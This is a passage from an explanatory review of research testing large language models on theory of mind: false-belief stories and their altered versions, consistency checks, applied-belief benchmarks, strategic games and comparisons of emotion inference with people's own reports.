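The human average is fairly easy to beat. Many of the original test-takers were undergraduates, and when Schlegel and colleagues gave the tests to 467 new participants online, with two of the tests shortened, the average was 62%, still well below the models' scores. The models could have seen some of the questions in training, since the full lists for three of the tests are available online. But they did best on GECo Regulation, whose questions are under copyright and which the researchers could not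 print, so memorised answers are unlikely to fully explain the models' scores.

Schlegel and colleagues also had ChatGPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, with answer keys. People found the new versions about as difficult as the originals on average, but this varied widely between tests. ChatGPT-4's version of STEM was so easy that people got 93% right. ChatGPT-4 mostly knew what people generally consider a sensible reading of a situation, which a model needs to know to write workable questions of this kind.

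### From stories to real people

High scores on these tests are good evidence that a model can follow who knows what in a text written to have an answer, and that it knows which feelings usually go with which events. Both abilities help when a user asks about a silent friend. But the Sally story includes everything needed to answer its question, while a user's account may leave out something important. Tests with complete stories cannot show whether a model would notice that something was missing and ask about it.

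Most of these tests also don't show how sure a model is. CogToM includes an "Ambiguous Story Task" about judging characters under uncertainty, but each of its questions has exactly one correct option. Street and colleagues had the models' probabilities for "true" and "false" but scored only the more probable answer, so a model that was 51% sure got the same mark as one that was 99% sure. Strachan and colleagues saw GPT-4's reluctance to commit in the faux pas test only because they let it answer in its own words. If they had made it choose between yes and no, it would probably have passed.

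## Altered stories and checks for consistency

A model that passes a story test may only have learned how such stories usually go. Researchers check this by altering the story. If Sally watches Anne move the marble from the basket to the box, the correct answer to where Sally will look changes from the basket to the box. If the only change is that the marble becomes a coin, the correct answer is still the basket. A model that relies on the usual version will answer "the basket" even when Sally saw the marble being moved.

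### A see-through bag of popcorn

The best-known alterations come from Ullman's (2023) reply to Kosinski, *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. It starts from a story about a bag full of popcorn with a label that reads "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag before, cannot see inside it, and reads the label. Asked to complete the sentence "She believes that the bag is full of", OpenAI's GPT-3.5 gave the correct answer, "chocolate", a probability of 99%.

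Ullman made the bag transparent and removed the statement that Sam could not see inside. Sam should now believe the bag contains popcorn, whatever the label says, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability and "popcorn" 0%. The missing word names what Sam believes, so these figures also show that the model was almost as confident in its wrong answer about her belief as in its right answer to the original story.

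The model made the same mistake when Sam could not read (98%), when a friend she trusted had told her about the popcorn (97%), and even when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). Irrelevant formatting could also change its answer. When Ullman had it complete a sentence about what Sam, delighted with her find, loves eating, it favoured "popcorn" by 58% to 36% for the transparent bag. An earlier version of his paper had reported "chocolate" as the favourite, and he later traced the difference to an accidental double space in the story.

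In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 correctly predicted that John would think the cat was in the basket. But when Ullman asked where Mark would think the cat was, the model gave a 99% probability to the basket, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

Ullman argues that such failures should count for more than a good average. If a program gets a hundred small multiplications right and then fails on 213 × 261, it would be misleading to say that it has mastered 99% of multiplication, because it has probably just memorised the small products. However, a failure does not always show what went wrong. In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the transparent-container story a little at a time. They concluded that models often fail because they do not infer that someone who sees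 a transparent container will recognise what is in it. If so, the models are wrong about what Sam believes partly because they lack common sense about containers.

### Stress tests on GPT-4

Shapira, Levy and colleagues tried Ullman's alterations on many more stories in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (2023). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to hints from his owner.

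On the original stories about moved objects, GPT-4 got 97.5% right. It got none right when the containers were transparent or when the object lay on a container rather than in it. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, had got 66.7% and 71.4% right on these altered versions, respectively. There were only 73 moved-object stories in all, so the percentages are imprecise, but chance is unlikely to explain a fall to zero. GPT-4 had apparently learned the standard story so well that it missed the exceptions.

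Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why models get altered stories wrong. People seldom write down the obvious, so a model trained on their writing may favour surprising continuations, such as a character being mistaken. Training a model to be helpful may also teach it to treat every detail as relevant, including a label that Sam has no need to read.

They also say the models were confident in their wrong answers, because the models gave the same answers on repeated tries. This is weak evidence, since they set the models to pick the most probable answer every time. A model that gave its answer a probability of only 51% would also have repeated it. Ullman's probabilities are much better evidence of overconfidence.

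The models in both studies, GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4, are now several generations old, and newer models may have trained on the published stories. Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, call this "training away" a failure. They compare it to a program that multiplies by looking up answers in a table and adds the correct product after each mistake. Its score rises, but it never learns to multiply. A current chatbot that answers the popcorn question correctly may be able to reason about transparent bags in general, or it may have learned only the answer to this story.

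Hu and colleagues therefore recommend testing models that researchers can download, because these do not change between tests. In 2026, three research teams did this with a set of stories that Ullman had not used, and found that newer downloadable models still made mistakes when a small change to a story reversed the correct answer.

### Forty-one models and the word "thinks"

Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, tested 41 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download. In one story, David stores wine in the garage and goes out for snacks. While he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. David should still expect to find it in the garage. In the altered version, which researchers call a true-belief story, he watches Marta move the wine before he leaves, so he should expect to find it in the fridge.

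Each story ends with an unfinished sentence, either "David thinks the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the". The researchers also varied which place the story mentions first and which it mentions last, to catch models that just repeat the first or last place mentioned. Twelve stories in 16 versions each made 192 passages. The researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the two places in each passage.

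A model counted as sensitive to David's knowledge if its probabilities reliably shifted towards the fridge when he had watched the move. Only 14 of the 41 models met this standard, even though it is low. A model could meet it by rating "garage" three times as likely as "fridge" when David was away, and twice as likely when he watched. It would still wrongly predict that he would look in the garage after watching the move.

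The models chose the correct place 56.4% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The best, versions of OLMo 2 from the Allen Institute for AI, reached 74.5%, and the 613 people who each completed one passage reached 82.7%. Whether David had watched also affected people's answers more than any model's.

Larger models tended to score higher, by about 8 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. But when Trott and colleagues separately tested seven bigger models, none scored above 73.4%, though all were sensitive to David's knowledge. They did not test the leading commercial models, which they think may well do better.

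The wording of the last sentence also mattered. Models were more likely to choose the garage, where the wine was at first, after "David thinks" than after "David goes to get". People showed the same effect, about as strongly as a typical model. Trott and colleagues suspect that the cause is how people use "thinks", which a model can learn from text alone. Someone who is sure that the wine is in the fridge would normally say that David *knows* it is there, so "thinks" hints that he may be wrong.

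In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on the same 192 passages and found that the hint helps when David is mistaken but hurts when he is not. The pattern is clear in three sizes of OLMo 2, which they tested at the end of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to continue text. The sizes are in billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

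| Story and last sentence | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| David was away, "goes to get" | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| David was away, "thinks" | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| David watched, "goes to get" | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| David watched, "thinks" | 69% | 19% | 35% |

The largest model scored 98% on false-belief stories with "thinks", so a tester who used only those stories might have considered the problem solved. When David had watched the move, it scored 35%, worse than guessing. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data and did not find the stories there, so these mistakes cannot come from memorising them. The model may still have learned the general pattern from similar stories.

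Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether the word "thinks" itself drives the answers by directly changing a model's internal activity. They recorded the activity of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 on pairs of passages that differed only in the last sentence, and calculated the difference that "thinks" made. Accuracy rose when they subtracted this difference from the model's activity on true-belief stories with "thinks", and also when they added it to the activity on false-belief stories without the word. This is good evidence that the word drives the answers, at least in that model.

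Training models to follow instructions reduced the problem somewhat, but training them to reason made parts of it worse. The reasoning models may have been at a disadvantage, though, because the researchers measured the probability of an immediate answer without letting the models reason first.

None of these studies tested ordinary requests for advice, but a user who writes "my friend thinks I'm angry with her" could nudge a model towards assuming the friend is wrong.

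### How the ability develops during training

Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, studied when the ability appears by giving the same passages to copies of models saved at different points in pretraining. They compared OLMo 2 with Pythia, an older family trained on less than a tenth as much text.

Pythia models of every size stayed near chance, as did the smallest OLMo 2 model. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models improved, but only late in training. A model apparently needs to be fairly large and trained on a lot of text to perform above chance on this task.

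Late in pretraining, the 13-billion-parameter model suddenly got worse at true-belief stories with "thinks" and, at about the same time, better at false-belief stories without the word. It would explain both changes if the model had become more likely to answer with the object's original location, regardless of what the character had seen. That cannot be all it learned, since it still did well on true-belief stories without "thinks". But someone tracking only its false-belief score would have seen steady progress and missed the new mistakes.

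The researchers also checked whether the model could follow the plot. As one would hope, it learned to report where the wine was at the start and at the end before it learned to predict where David would look. But other answers were inconsistent. The model could usually identify Marta as the person who had moved the wine, yet when the last sentence began "Marta thinks", it favoured the place she had moved the wine from, the same mistake GPT-3.5 had made about Mark and the cat. The model also tended to name Marta when asked who had originally put the wine in the garage, although it was David.

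Later training improved the model's answers to false-belief stories without "thinks" but left the trouble with the word unchanged.

### Checking a model against itself

The answers about Marta contradict each other, which makes them suspect even without an answer key. *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tests for such contradictions systematically. Someone who understands Jason can predict what he will do from what he believes and wants, and can also infer from what he does what he probably believes or wants. If both judgements draw on the same understanding of Jason, they should agree.

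The researchers tested a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o on a story about Jason, who stands next to a closed box, about 50 steps from a covered basket. Each container holds apples, oranges or both. Jason has beliefs about what is in each one, and he likes at least one of the two fruits. GPT-4o had to predict which container he would open for each of the 243 combinations of beliefs, tastes and actual contents.

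GPT-4o's predictions agreed best with rules that accounted for Jason's beliefs, his tastes and the effort of walking. The task was easy, since Jason goes to the nearby box 85% of the time under these rules. But GPT-4o's predictions agreed less well with a rule under which Jason always goes to the nearby box, so it was not just using that shortcut.

Muchovej and colleagues then set the same problem at a film festival. One film starts in 5 minutes and another in 90, and the character has beliefs about whether each is an action film, a romance or both. The early film corresponds to the nearby box, the late one to the distant basket, and the genres to the fruits. Under their rules, every case in one setting has an exact counterpart in the other.

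GPT-4o's answers in the two settings were only loosely related, with a correlation of 0.48 for predictions of what the character would do, 0.78 for beliefs inferred from actions, and 0.18 for inferred tastes. The two settings are not quite equivalent, because someone who prefers apples might happily walk 50 steps for them but not wait 85 minutes longer for a romance. This could explain some of the mismatch, but probably not a correlation as low as 0.18.

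The last test compared predictions and inferences within each setting, with Bayes' rule as the link. For Jason's tastes, the rule can be written as

P(tastes | action, beliefs) ∝ P(action | tastes, beliefs) × P(tastes).

After we see what Jason does, the probability that he has certain tastes is proportional to how likely he would be to act that way if he had them, multiplied by how likely he was to have them before we saw him act. Going from predictions to inferences in this way is called Bayesian inversion.

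Suppose Jason believes the nearby box holds only oranges and the distant basket only apples. Before he moves, his three possible preferences are equally likely. He then walks to the basket.

| Jason likes | Probability before he moves | Predicted chance that he walks to the basket | Probability after he does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only apples | 33.3% | 95% | 79% |
| Both | 33.3% | 20% | 17% |
| Only oranges | 33.3% | 5% | 4% |

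Each value in the last column is the product of the two values before it, divided by the sum of all three products. A model that makes these predictions should therefore give a 79% probability that Jason likes only apples. If it gives 37% when asked directly, something seems to be wrong.

It may not be, because the result depends on the starting probabilities. If the model assumes that 80% of people like both fruits and only 10% like apples alone, the same predictions do lead to 37%. Muchovej and colleagues also used a looser check that avoids this problem, testing whether GPT-4o would predict the original action from the mental state it had inferred. If it concludes that Jason likes only oranges but predicts that such a person would open the box, it has not explained why he walked to the basket.

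GPT-4o scored below the near-perfect level the researchers expected on both checks, in both settings. They conclude that its predictions are unrelated to its inferences, but falling short of near-perfect scores doesn't show that. They also give no human scores for comparison. They write about language models in general but tested only this one model from 2024, and newer models may do better or worse.

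Checking for consistency is promising because it can work where nobody knows the right answer. Suppose a chatbot concludes from three days of silence that a user's friend is angry. If it also predicts that this friend, when angry, would have written back within the hour, it has contradicted itself, and the user can see this without asking the friend. Consistent answers prove much less, because a model that interpreted every friend's silence as anger and predicted that every angry friend would stay silent would be perfectly consistent and often wrong.

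### Human answers or human reasoning

Hu and colleagues think much of the dispute about theory of mind in language models arises because researchers use two different standards. Some ask whether a model gives the same answers as people, and others ask whether it reaches those answers by the same kind of process. Most claims of success use the first standard, while researchers who alter stories usually have the second in mind, so both sides can be right.

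Hu and colleagues prefer to study how a system reaches its answers. They imagine an engineer who hears that animals show self-recognition by touching a red dot on their own forehead when they see it in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot passes the test, but nobody would say it recognises itself. They add that testers can never cover every social situation, so a list of correct answers will always be incomplete.

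Hu and colleagues point out that people also did worse on alterations like Ullman's in the research by Strachan and colleagues, although the models did significantly worse than people. Altered stories are often longer and require other knowledge, such as knowledge about transparent plastic. They may also mislead careful readers. If a story mentions that Sam cannot smell or taste what is in the bag, a reader may wonder why the writer included this and decide that the label must matter after all, which someone watching the scene would have no reason to do. Testers therefore need to measure how well people do on the altered version instead of assuming that people would get everything right.

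Another reply is that a model can make useful predictions without copying human reasoning, which has its own faults. The word "thinks" leads people and models into much the same errors, and a model without this human bias would do better on the true-belief stories. Muchovej and colleagues accept part of this argument, since their consistency checks do not require a model to reason as people do.

How a model reaches its answers affects how far people can trust a good score. This is true even for a user who wants to know why a friend is silent, for whom accuracy matters more than whether the model reasons like a person. A model that relies on how similar stories usually go will do well on ordinary cases and fail, perhaps with 95% confidence, when one detail makes the case unusual. People may be especially likely to ask for help with unusual cases.

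### Claims that these tests rule out

The altered stories show that GPT-3.5 and the early GPT-4 could not reliably work out what a character believed. Their high scores on the standard stories did not carry over to versions with simple changes. For newer models, a high score on false-belief stories alone cannot establish that a model tracks what people know, because OLMo 2 scored 98% on one set of these stories while failing most of the matching true-belief stories.

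Fourteen of the 41 models did make some use of what the characters knew, and the largest OLMo 2 got most stories right in both conditions when the last sentence did not contain "thinks". None of this evidence shows that the best models of late 2026 make the same mistakes.

Even a model that passed every altered story might not consider another person's beliefs unprompted. *Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) argues that using theory of mind requires first noticing that someone's beliefs matter and then working out what they are. Story tests largely remove the need for the first step. In the paper's test, GPT-4o was nearly perfect at identifying how many layers of belief a question involved, because the question made the number obvious. A user who asks only "What should I write to her?" doesn't indicate that anyone's beliefs are involved.

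## Tests that require using the inference

A model can correctly state what someone believes and then fail to use that information. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that his father is in hospital, that he has told nobody, and that a friend joked about hospitals at dinner. The model may correctly say that the friend did not know about the father and still call her joke cruel, even though a fair judgment depends on what she knew.

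Researchers distinguish explicit theory of mind, which is naming what someone believes, from applied theory of mind, which is using that belief to predict or judge behaviour. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) cites clinical research on people who also have a gap between the two, identifying others' beliefs correctly but not using them to predict what those others will do.

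### Mary and the mouldy chips

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this difference, and a later version adds results for newer models. It has 1,147 two-sentence stories. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy chips, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The story doesn't mention what Mary sees or thinks, so the reader has to realise that she can't see into the can.

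Each story comes with three questions. Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould? Will she pay for the chips or report the mould? Given that she paid, was that reasonable? The correct answers are that she is unaware, that she will pay, and that paying was reasonable. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time on each question.

| Model | What she knows | What she will do | Whether it was reasonable |
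|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

GPT-5, from August 2025, is the newest of the 21 models. It almost always recognised that Mary was unaware of the mould, yet it often predicted that she would report it and usually judged her unreasonable for paying. It did worse than OpenAI's older o1-preview at both predicting and judging her behaviour, so the gap between inferring what someone knows and using that inference had not narrowed steadily with newer models.

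SimpleToM has the same weakness as the original faux pas test, which is that the right answers never change. The main character is always unaware, and what she does is always reasonable. Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters got 91.8% on the awareness question, while the version with 3 billion got only 62.1%. The smaller model probably did better only because it tended to answer "no". Similarly, a model reluctant to call anything involving mouldy food "reasonable" would do badly on the last question even if it understood that Mary didn't know about the mould. Gu and colleagues reworded that question for three models and none got above 30%, so the low scores weren't due to one particular wording. To rule out a general reluctance, they would need matching stories in which Mary knows about the mould.

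Models scored much higher when the researchers reminded them of their own answer about Mary's awareness by putting it back into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but only 42.2% on judgement. A general instruction to consider everyone's mental state made little difference.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects, and all three models the researchers tried it on scored below 40% on judgement. One of GPT-4o's answers shows why. Emily has a venomous snake hidden in her toolbox, and a neighbour sees her carrying the toolbox. GPT-4o reasoned at length about the danger and predicted that the neighbour, concerned mainly about safety, would call animal control. It didn't check whether the neighbour could know about the snake. More reasoning of this kind doesn't help much.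 OpenAI's o1 gained only about one percentage point on each question when the researchers raised its reasoning effort.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 97.1% when given both a reminder and a reasoning prompt. It could evidently answer these questions once it was told which belief mattered, but a user asking for advice is unlikely to point that out.

Saxena and colleagues studied how much of this ability three small open models could recover. One of them, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, scored 99.4% on awareness questions and 28.9% on behaviour questions. A reminder raised its behaviour score to 63.2%, and a little extra training on a solved question from a related story raised it to 69.7%. Showing the model the solved question without training on it raised its behaviour score to 66.0% but lowered its judgement score from 26.2% to 14.0%.

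According to Saxena and colleagues, recovery shows that ordinary testing understates what a model can do with help. It doesn't show that the model already had the necessary knowledge, because it may have learned some of it from the solved questions. The exact percentages also depend on the method. Gu and colleagues had reported 54.6% on judgement for the same Llama model, about twice what Saxena and colleagues found. The largest model in the newer study has 20 billion parameters, and it is unclear whether the leading models of late 2026 still have the gap.

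### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue that a good predictor may still fail to use its predictions when it acts. They call the ability to predict another agent literal theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to that agent functional theory of mind. By their definition, even SimpleToM's question about what Mary will do tests only literal theory of mind, because answering it requires only a prediction.

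They measure literal theory of mind by how many of a partner's moves a model predicts correctly. For functional theory of mind they use regret, which is how much less the model earned than the best possible player would have earned against the same partner:

regret = (r\*₁ − r₁) + (r\*₂ − r₂) + … + (r\*ₜ − rₜ)

Here r is the model's payoff in each of t rounds, and r\* is the best player's payoff in the same round. Suppose the partner always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, where a win scores 1 point, a tie 0, and a loss -1. The best player always plays paper and scores 1 point a round. A player who chooses at random averages 0, so its regret is 1 per round.

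Riemer and colleagues had models play 100 rounds of rock, paper, scissors against partners this simple. Meta's LLaMA-2 70B predicted 96.8% of the partner's moves, but its regret was 0.97 per round, about the same as for random play. A player who is 97% sure of rock should almost always play paper, so the model behaved as if it were far less sure than its predictions implied. Choosing evenly among the three moves is a sensible defence against an unknown opponent, who can't exploit it, but it ignores what the model has learned about a partner who has played rock fifty times in a row.

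The same pattern appeared in two other games, the prisoner's dilemma and the "battle of the sexes". In the latter, two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The figures below are for Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, again playing with partners who never changed their move.

| Game | Moves predicted correctly | Regret per round if it had followed its predictions | Actual regret per round |
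|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 96.7% | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| Battle of the sexes | 97.3% | 0.22 | 2.06 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 97.8% | 0.10 | 0.95 |

It is less clear that this is a failure of theory of mind. Even when the researchers told Llama 3 70B its partner's next move in rock-paper-scissors, it had a regret of 0.24 per round, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned the game by trial and error. A model that has been told its partner will play rock and still doesn't play paper has trouble choosing a reply, not understanding its partner. Riemer and colleagues attribute much of this to difficulty reasoning over a long record of past rounds.

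A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, showed the reverse pattern. Its regret in rock-paper-scissors was only 0.07, although it predicted just 63.7% of its partner's moves when asked. Against partners that responded to its earlier moves, it did well in the battle of the sexes but badly in the other two games.

Riemer and colleagues conclude that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are "broken" because they test only literal theory of mind. The benchmarks are modeled on tests designed for people. A tester can assume that a person who expects an opponent to play rock will play paper. That assumption is unsafe with language models, as the contradictions between GPT-4o's predictions and inferences about Jason also suggest. Van Duijn and colleagues call the problem a "knowing-doing gap".

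The conclusion is too strong for some purposes. Riemer and colleagues accept that prediction alone may be enough when a person wants insight and will make the decision himself. This applies to a user who only asks a chatbot why his friend is silent. If he asks it to write his next message to her, prediction alone is not enough, because the message has to fit what the model has concluded about her.

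Newer models still show a gap between answering questions about what others know and acting on that knowledge, but which they do better depends on the task. *EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests teams of model-controlled agents in a simulated house, where each agent has private information and can send only a few messages. On the harder of two sets of tasks, none of seven models, including GPT-5.4, completed any task in all three attempts, though they averaged 45% on questions about what their teammates knew. These low scores are partly by design, since the program that wrote the tasks worked mostly from examples that leading models had failed. On the other set, Google's Gemini Pro did better at acting than at answering, completing the task in 39% of attempts but scoring only 28% on the questions.

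### Reasoning depth in two games

Playing against a partner who always chooses rock requires little inference about what the partner is thinking. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (Sohail, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used opponents that adapt. It compared 251 people with 2,099 runs of models from DeepSeek, Google and OpenAI. The runs are repeated games by the same few models, so they are not comparable to 2,099 different people.

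In the inspection game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. Shirking is the better choice only if the employer doesn't inspect. The people and models played the employee in all 150 rounds.

An employee can think about this at several depths. At depth zero, he repeats whichever choice has had the best results and ignores the employer's point of view. At depth one, he tracks how often the employer inspects, and he works when inspections are frequent. At depth two, he realises that the employer is tracking him too, so working for a few rounds now will make inspections rarer and shirking safer later.

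After several rounds of shirking without an inspection, a depth-zero player keeps shirking, while a depth-two player expects the employer to catch on and may switch to working. Sohail and colleagues wrote each strategy as a formula that gives the probability of working in each round, and checked which formula best predicted a player's choices. They then simulated the best formula to see whether it produced similar choices.

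The depth-two formula fitted both people and GPT-5 best. The simulation of GPT-5 matched how often GPT-5 worked and what it earned, but the simulation switched between working and shirking in 43% of rounds, while GPT-5 switched in 53%. The formula therefore describes GPT-5's play only roughly, and even a perfect fit would not show that GPT-5 made the same calculation internally.

The researchers also told three of the models to predict the employer's choice before making their own. They did not try this with GPT-5, which reasons before answering anyway.

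| Player | Average payoff per round | After predicting first | Accuracy of those predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 18.5 | 27.8 | Better than chance |
| DeepSeek | 18.0 | 25.1 | No different from chance |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2 | 22.4 | Worse than chance |
| GPT-5 | 26.6 | | |
| People | about 27 | | |

GPT-5 and people earned about the same. Surprisingly, predicting first helped all three other models, even though DeepSeek's predictions were no better than chance and Gemini's were worse than chance. Better insight into the employer can't explain DeepSeek's and Gemini's gains.

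The models' behaviour without the instruction suggests another explanation. DeepSeek had worked in only 1.4% of rounds and almost never changed its choice. An employer that tracks its employee's choices soon learns to inspect one who nearly always shirks. When DeepSeek had to predict first, it worked in about 40% of rounds and switched often. Against this employer, even poorly timed switching probably earns more than constant shirking. A tester who saw only the payoffs might have concluded that DeepSeek had learned to predict its opponent's choices.

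In rock-paper-scissors, the opponents reasoned at depth zero, one or two, and players faced each kind for 40 rounds. GPT-5 scored higher than people against all three. It did better against opponents that reasoned more deeply, while people did slightly worse and DeepSeek much worse. Telling DeepSeek to predict first did not raise its overall score in this game.

The models had a list of the last ten rounds in their prompts and no time limit, while people had to remember those rounds and choose within three seconds. GPT-5's lead may therefore come as much from having a record of the game as from any skill at inferring what an opponent is thinking.

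All the opponents were algorithms, although the people believed that they were playing against another person. The employer's algorithm used a formula fitted to the play of real people. But it applied the same formula for all 150 rounds, whereas a person might have played differently after getting bored or annoyed.

### Planting beliefs and choosing the same word

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues, 2026) reversed the Sally–Anne test. Models had to give Sally a false belief, for instance by sending her out of the room and then moving the object. In each of 600 tasks, the model received a list of beliefs that certain characters should end up with, some of them about other characters' beliefs. It could move people and objects but could not persuade anyone by talking.

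GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the tasks that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 34%. Forty people, using a click-and-drag version, scored between Gemini and GPT-5. The people's results varied less than GPT-5's between settings such as a hospital and a wedding. Both models and people were better at producing true beliefs than false ones. Slater and colleagues find this encouraging because it may make models better at informing people than at deceiving them. However, the difference was much smaller for GPT-5 than for the other capable models.

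Each task also had a version in which the model only answered questions about a finished story. GPT-5's failures on these questions predicted little about its actions. It acted successfully in 82% of the false-belief tasks whose questions it had answered correctly, and in 73% of those whose questions it had failed, so testing it with the questions alone would have underestimated it. Yet GPT-5 also usually judged Mary unreasonable for buying the chips, so a model's success at using beliefs in one kind of task is weak evidence that it can use them in another.

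*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026) tests whether two copies of a model can cooperate without exchanging messages. Each copy gets a different profession, such as tailor or surgeon, and both get the same four words: *bicycle*, *scalpel*, *fabric* and *stitches*. They win if they choose the same word. If each knows the other's profession, the natural choice is "stitches", which suits both. If only the tailor knows the other's profession, it should choose "scalpel", because the surgeon has no reason to think of fabric. If neither knows, Rocca and colleagues expect both to choose "bicycle", the only word unrelated to either job.

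Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice nearly every time in the first two situations. When neither player knew the other's profession, it struggled unless the prompt told it to consider what the other player knew. Most of the other 13 models scored only 20% to 30% when one player knew more than the other. The most common mistake was that the better-informed player failed to allow for its partner's ignorance. In other failed games, the models correctly described what both players knew in their written reasoning but still chose different words.

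Gemini 3.1 Pro had some advantages because it also wrote the word lists and, like every model, played only with a copy of itself. Two copies may choose alike because they share tendencies, without either working out what the other knows. Nobody has yet given the game to pairs of people, who might not find "bicycle" an obvious choice either.

### From games to feelings

In all these games, the rules specify the other player's goal, so the model has to infer only what that player knows or how that player chooses. With a silent friend, it would also have to infer what she wants. Riemer and colleagues acknowledge that an agent's actions alone may not reveal its emotional state.

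Players in repeated games can also correct their mistakes. An employee who misjudges the employer loses points at once and has many more rounds to adjust, whereas a chatbot that misreads the friend may never find out. A tester also can't calculate the chatbot's regret, because nobody has specified what a kind message or another week of silence is worth to the friend.

GPT-5's results are good evidence that it can work out the rule a player follows from a record of moves, and that it can plan around what obedient characters have and haven't seen. Keeping track of what someone has seen is useful in ordinary life too, and the user with the sick father needed a model that could do it. But the algorithms had no feelings for GPT-5 to infer, and Slater and colleagues say that their own results offer no insight into how models would handle desires, intentions or emotions. Winning every one of these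 games therefore wouldn't show that a model can tell whether the friend is hurt.

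## Comparing a model's reading with what the person reported

Researchers can check whether a model has read someone's feelings correctly by asking that person. They can't do this with Schlegel and colleagues' emotional-intelligence tests, because the characters in them are invented. When scored against a real person's own report, recent models do about as well as human observers, and often better, but both are frequently wrong.

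### Felt, expressed and perceived emotion

A person may feel one emotion and express another, and a reader may perceive a third. Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026), in *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, collected all three for social media posts that combine text with a picture. They asked 1,101 people in the UK and Ireland for 7,200 of their own posts. Participants described the event behind each post, the main emotion they had felt and the main emotion the post expressed. Three readers then guessed the participants' answers for each of 1,440 posts.

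The felt and expressed emotions differed in about 10% of posts, ranging from 2% of posts that expressed joy to 15% of those that expressed disgust. Such differences may be more common in everyday life, because the researchers asked for posts about events that had made the author angry, sad and so on, and people probably picked posts that showed the feeling.

Readers made mistakes even when authors expressed what they felt. One author posted a picture to commemorate a mother who had died, and labelled it as sad. Of three readers, one guessed that someone had died. The other two chose joy, and one of them supposed that the man in the picture had made the woman proud. Many datasets treat the readers' majority answer as correct. Here that would be joy, so a model that answered "sadness" would be marked wrong even though it agreed with the author.

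Bagdon and colleagues measured how well a reader's emotion labels match the author's using a score called F1, which combines precision and recall. For sadness, precision is the share of posts the reader called sad that the author also called sad. Recall is the share of posts the author called sad that the reader also called sad.

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1. A reader who calls every post sad has perfect recall but low precision, and so gets a poor score.

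Averaged over six emotions, readers agreed with each other at an F1 of 0.57 but with the author at only 0.47. For joy, the figures were 0.82 and 0.58. Taking the majority vote of the three readers raised the score against the author only to 0.48, because voting removes only the mistakes that readers make separately.

Language models may do especially well when the correct answers come from readers' judgements rather than from the person whose feelings are being inferred. Gandhi, Lynch and colleagues (2024) found in *Human-like affective cognition in foundation models* that three leading models sometimes predicted the most common human judgement of an invented scene better than the average person did, which they call "superhuman". Tak and Gratch (2024) found in *GPT-4 Emulates Average-Human Emotional Cognition from a Third-Person Perspective* that GPT-4's answers matched people's judgements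 of others' emotions better than people's reports of their own. A model that has learned what people usually say about a situation would show both results.

Many of the readers' mistakes came from misunderstanding what had happened. When Bagdon and colleagues sorted the guesses by how closely the reader's description of the event matched the author's, F1 rose from 0.34 in the lowest quarter to 0.61 in the highest. They also trained a small model on posts labelled by their authors. It scored 0.51 when given the post and 0.60 when given the author's description of the event instead, with the emotion words removed. Knowing the facts helps a lot but isn't always enough to tell what the person felt.

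### Recovering what an author meant to express

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, compared people and large language models directly. They collected 729 posts from 123 social media users in the United States. The person who wrote each post ticked every emotion it expressed, from a list of 27 plus "neutral".

Six other people then labelled each post. Three shared the author's age group, gender and race, and three differed in at least two of these. The researchers gave the same screenshots and similar instructions to five models from 2024: GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two versions of Gemini 1.5. They took a majority vote within each group and compared it with the author's labels.

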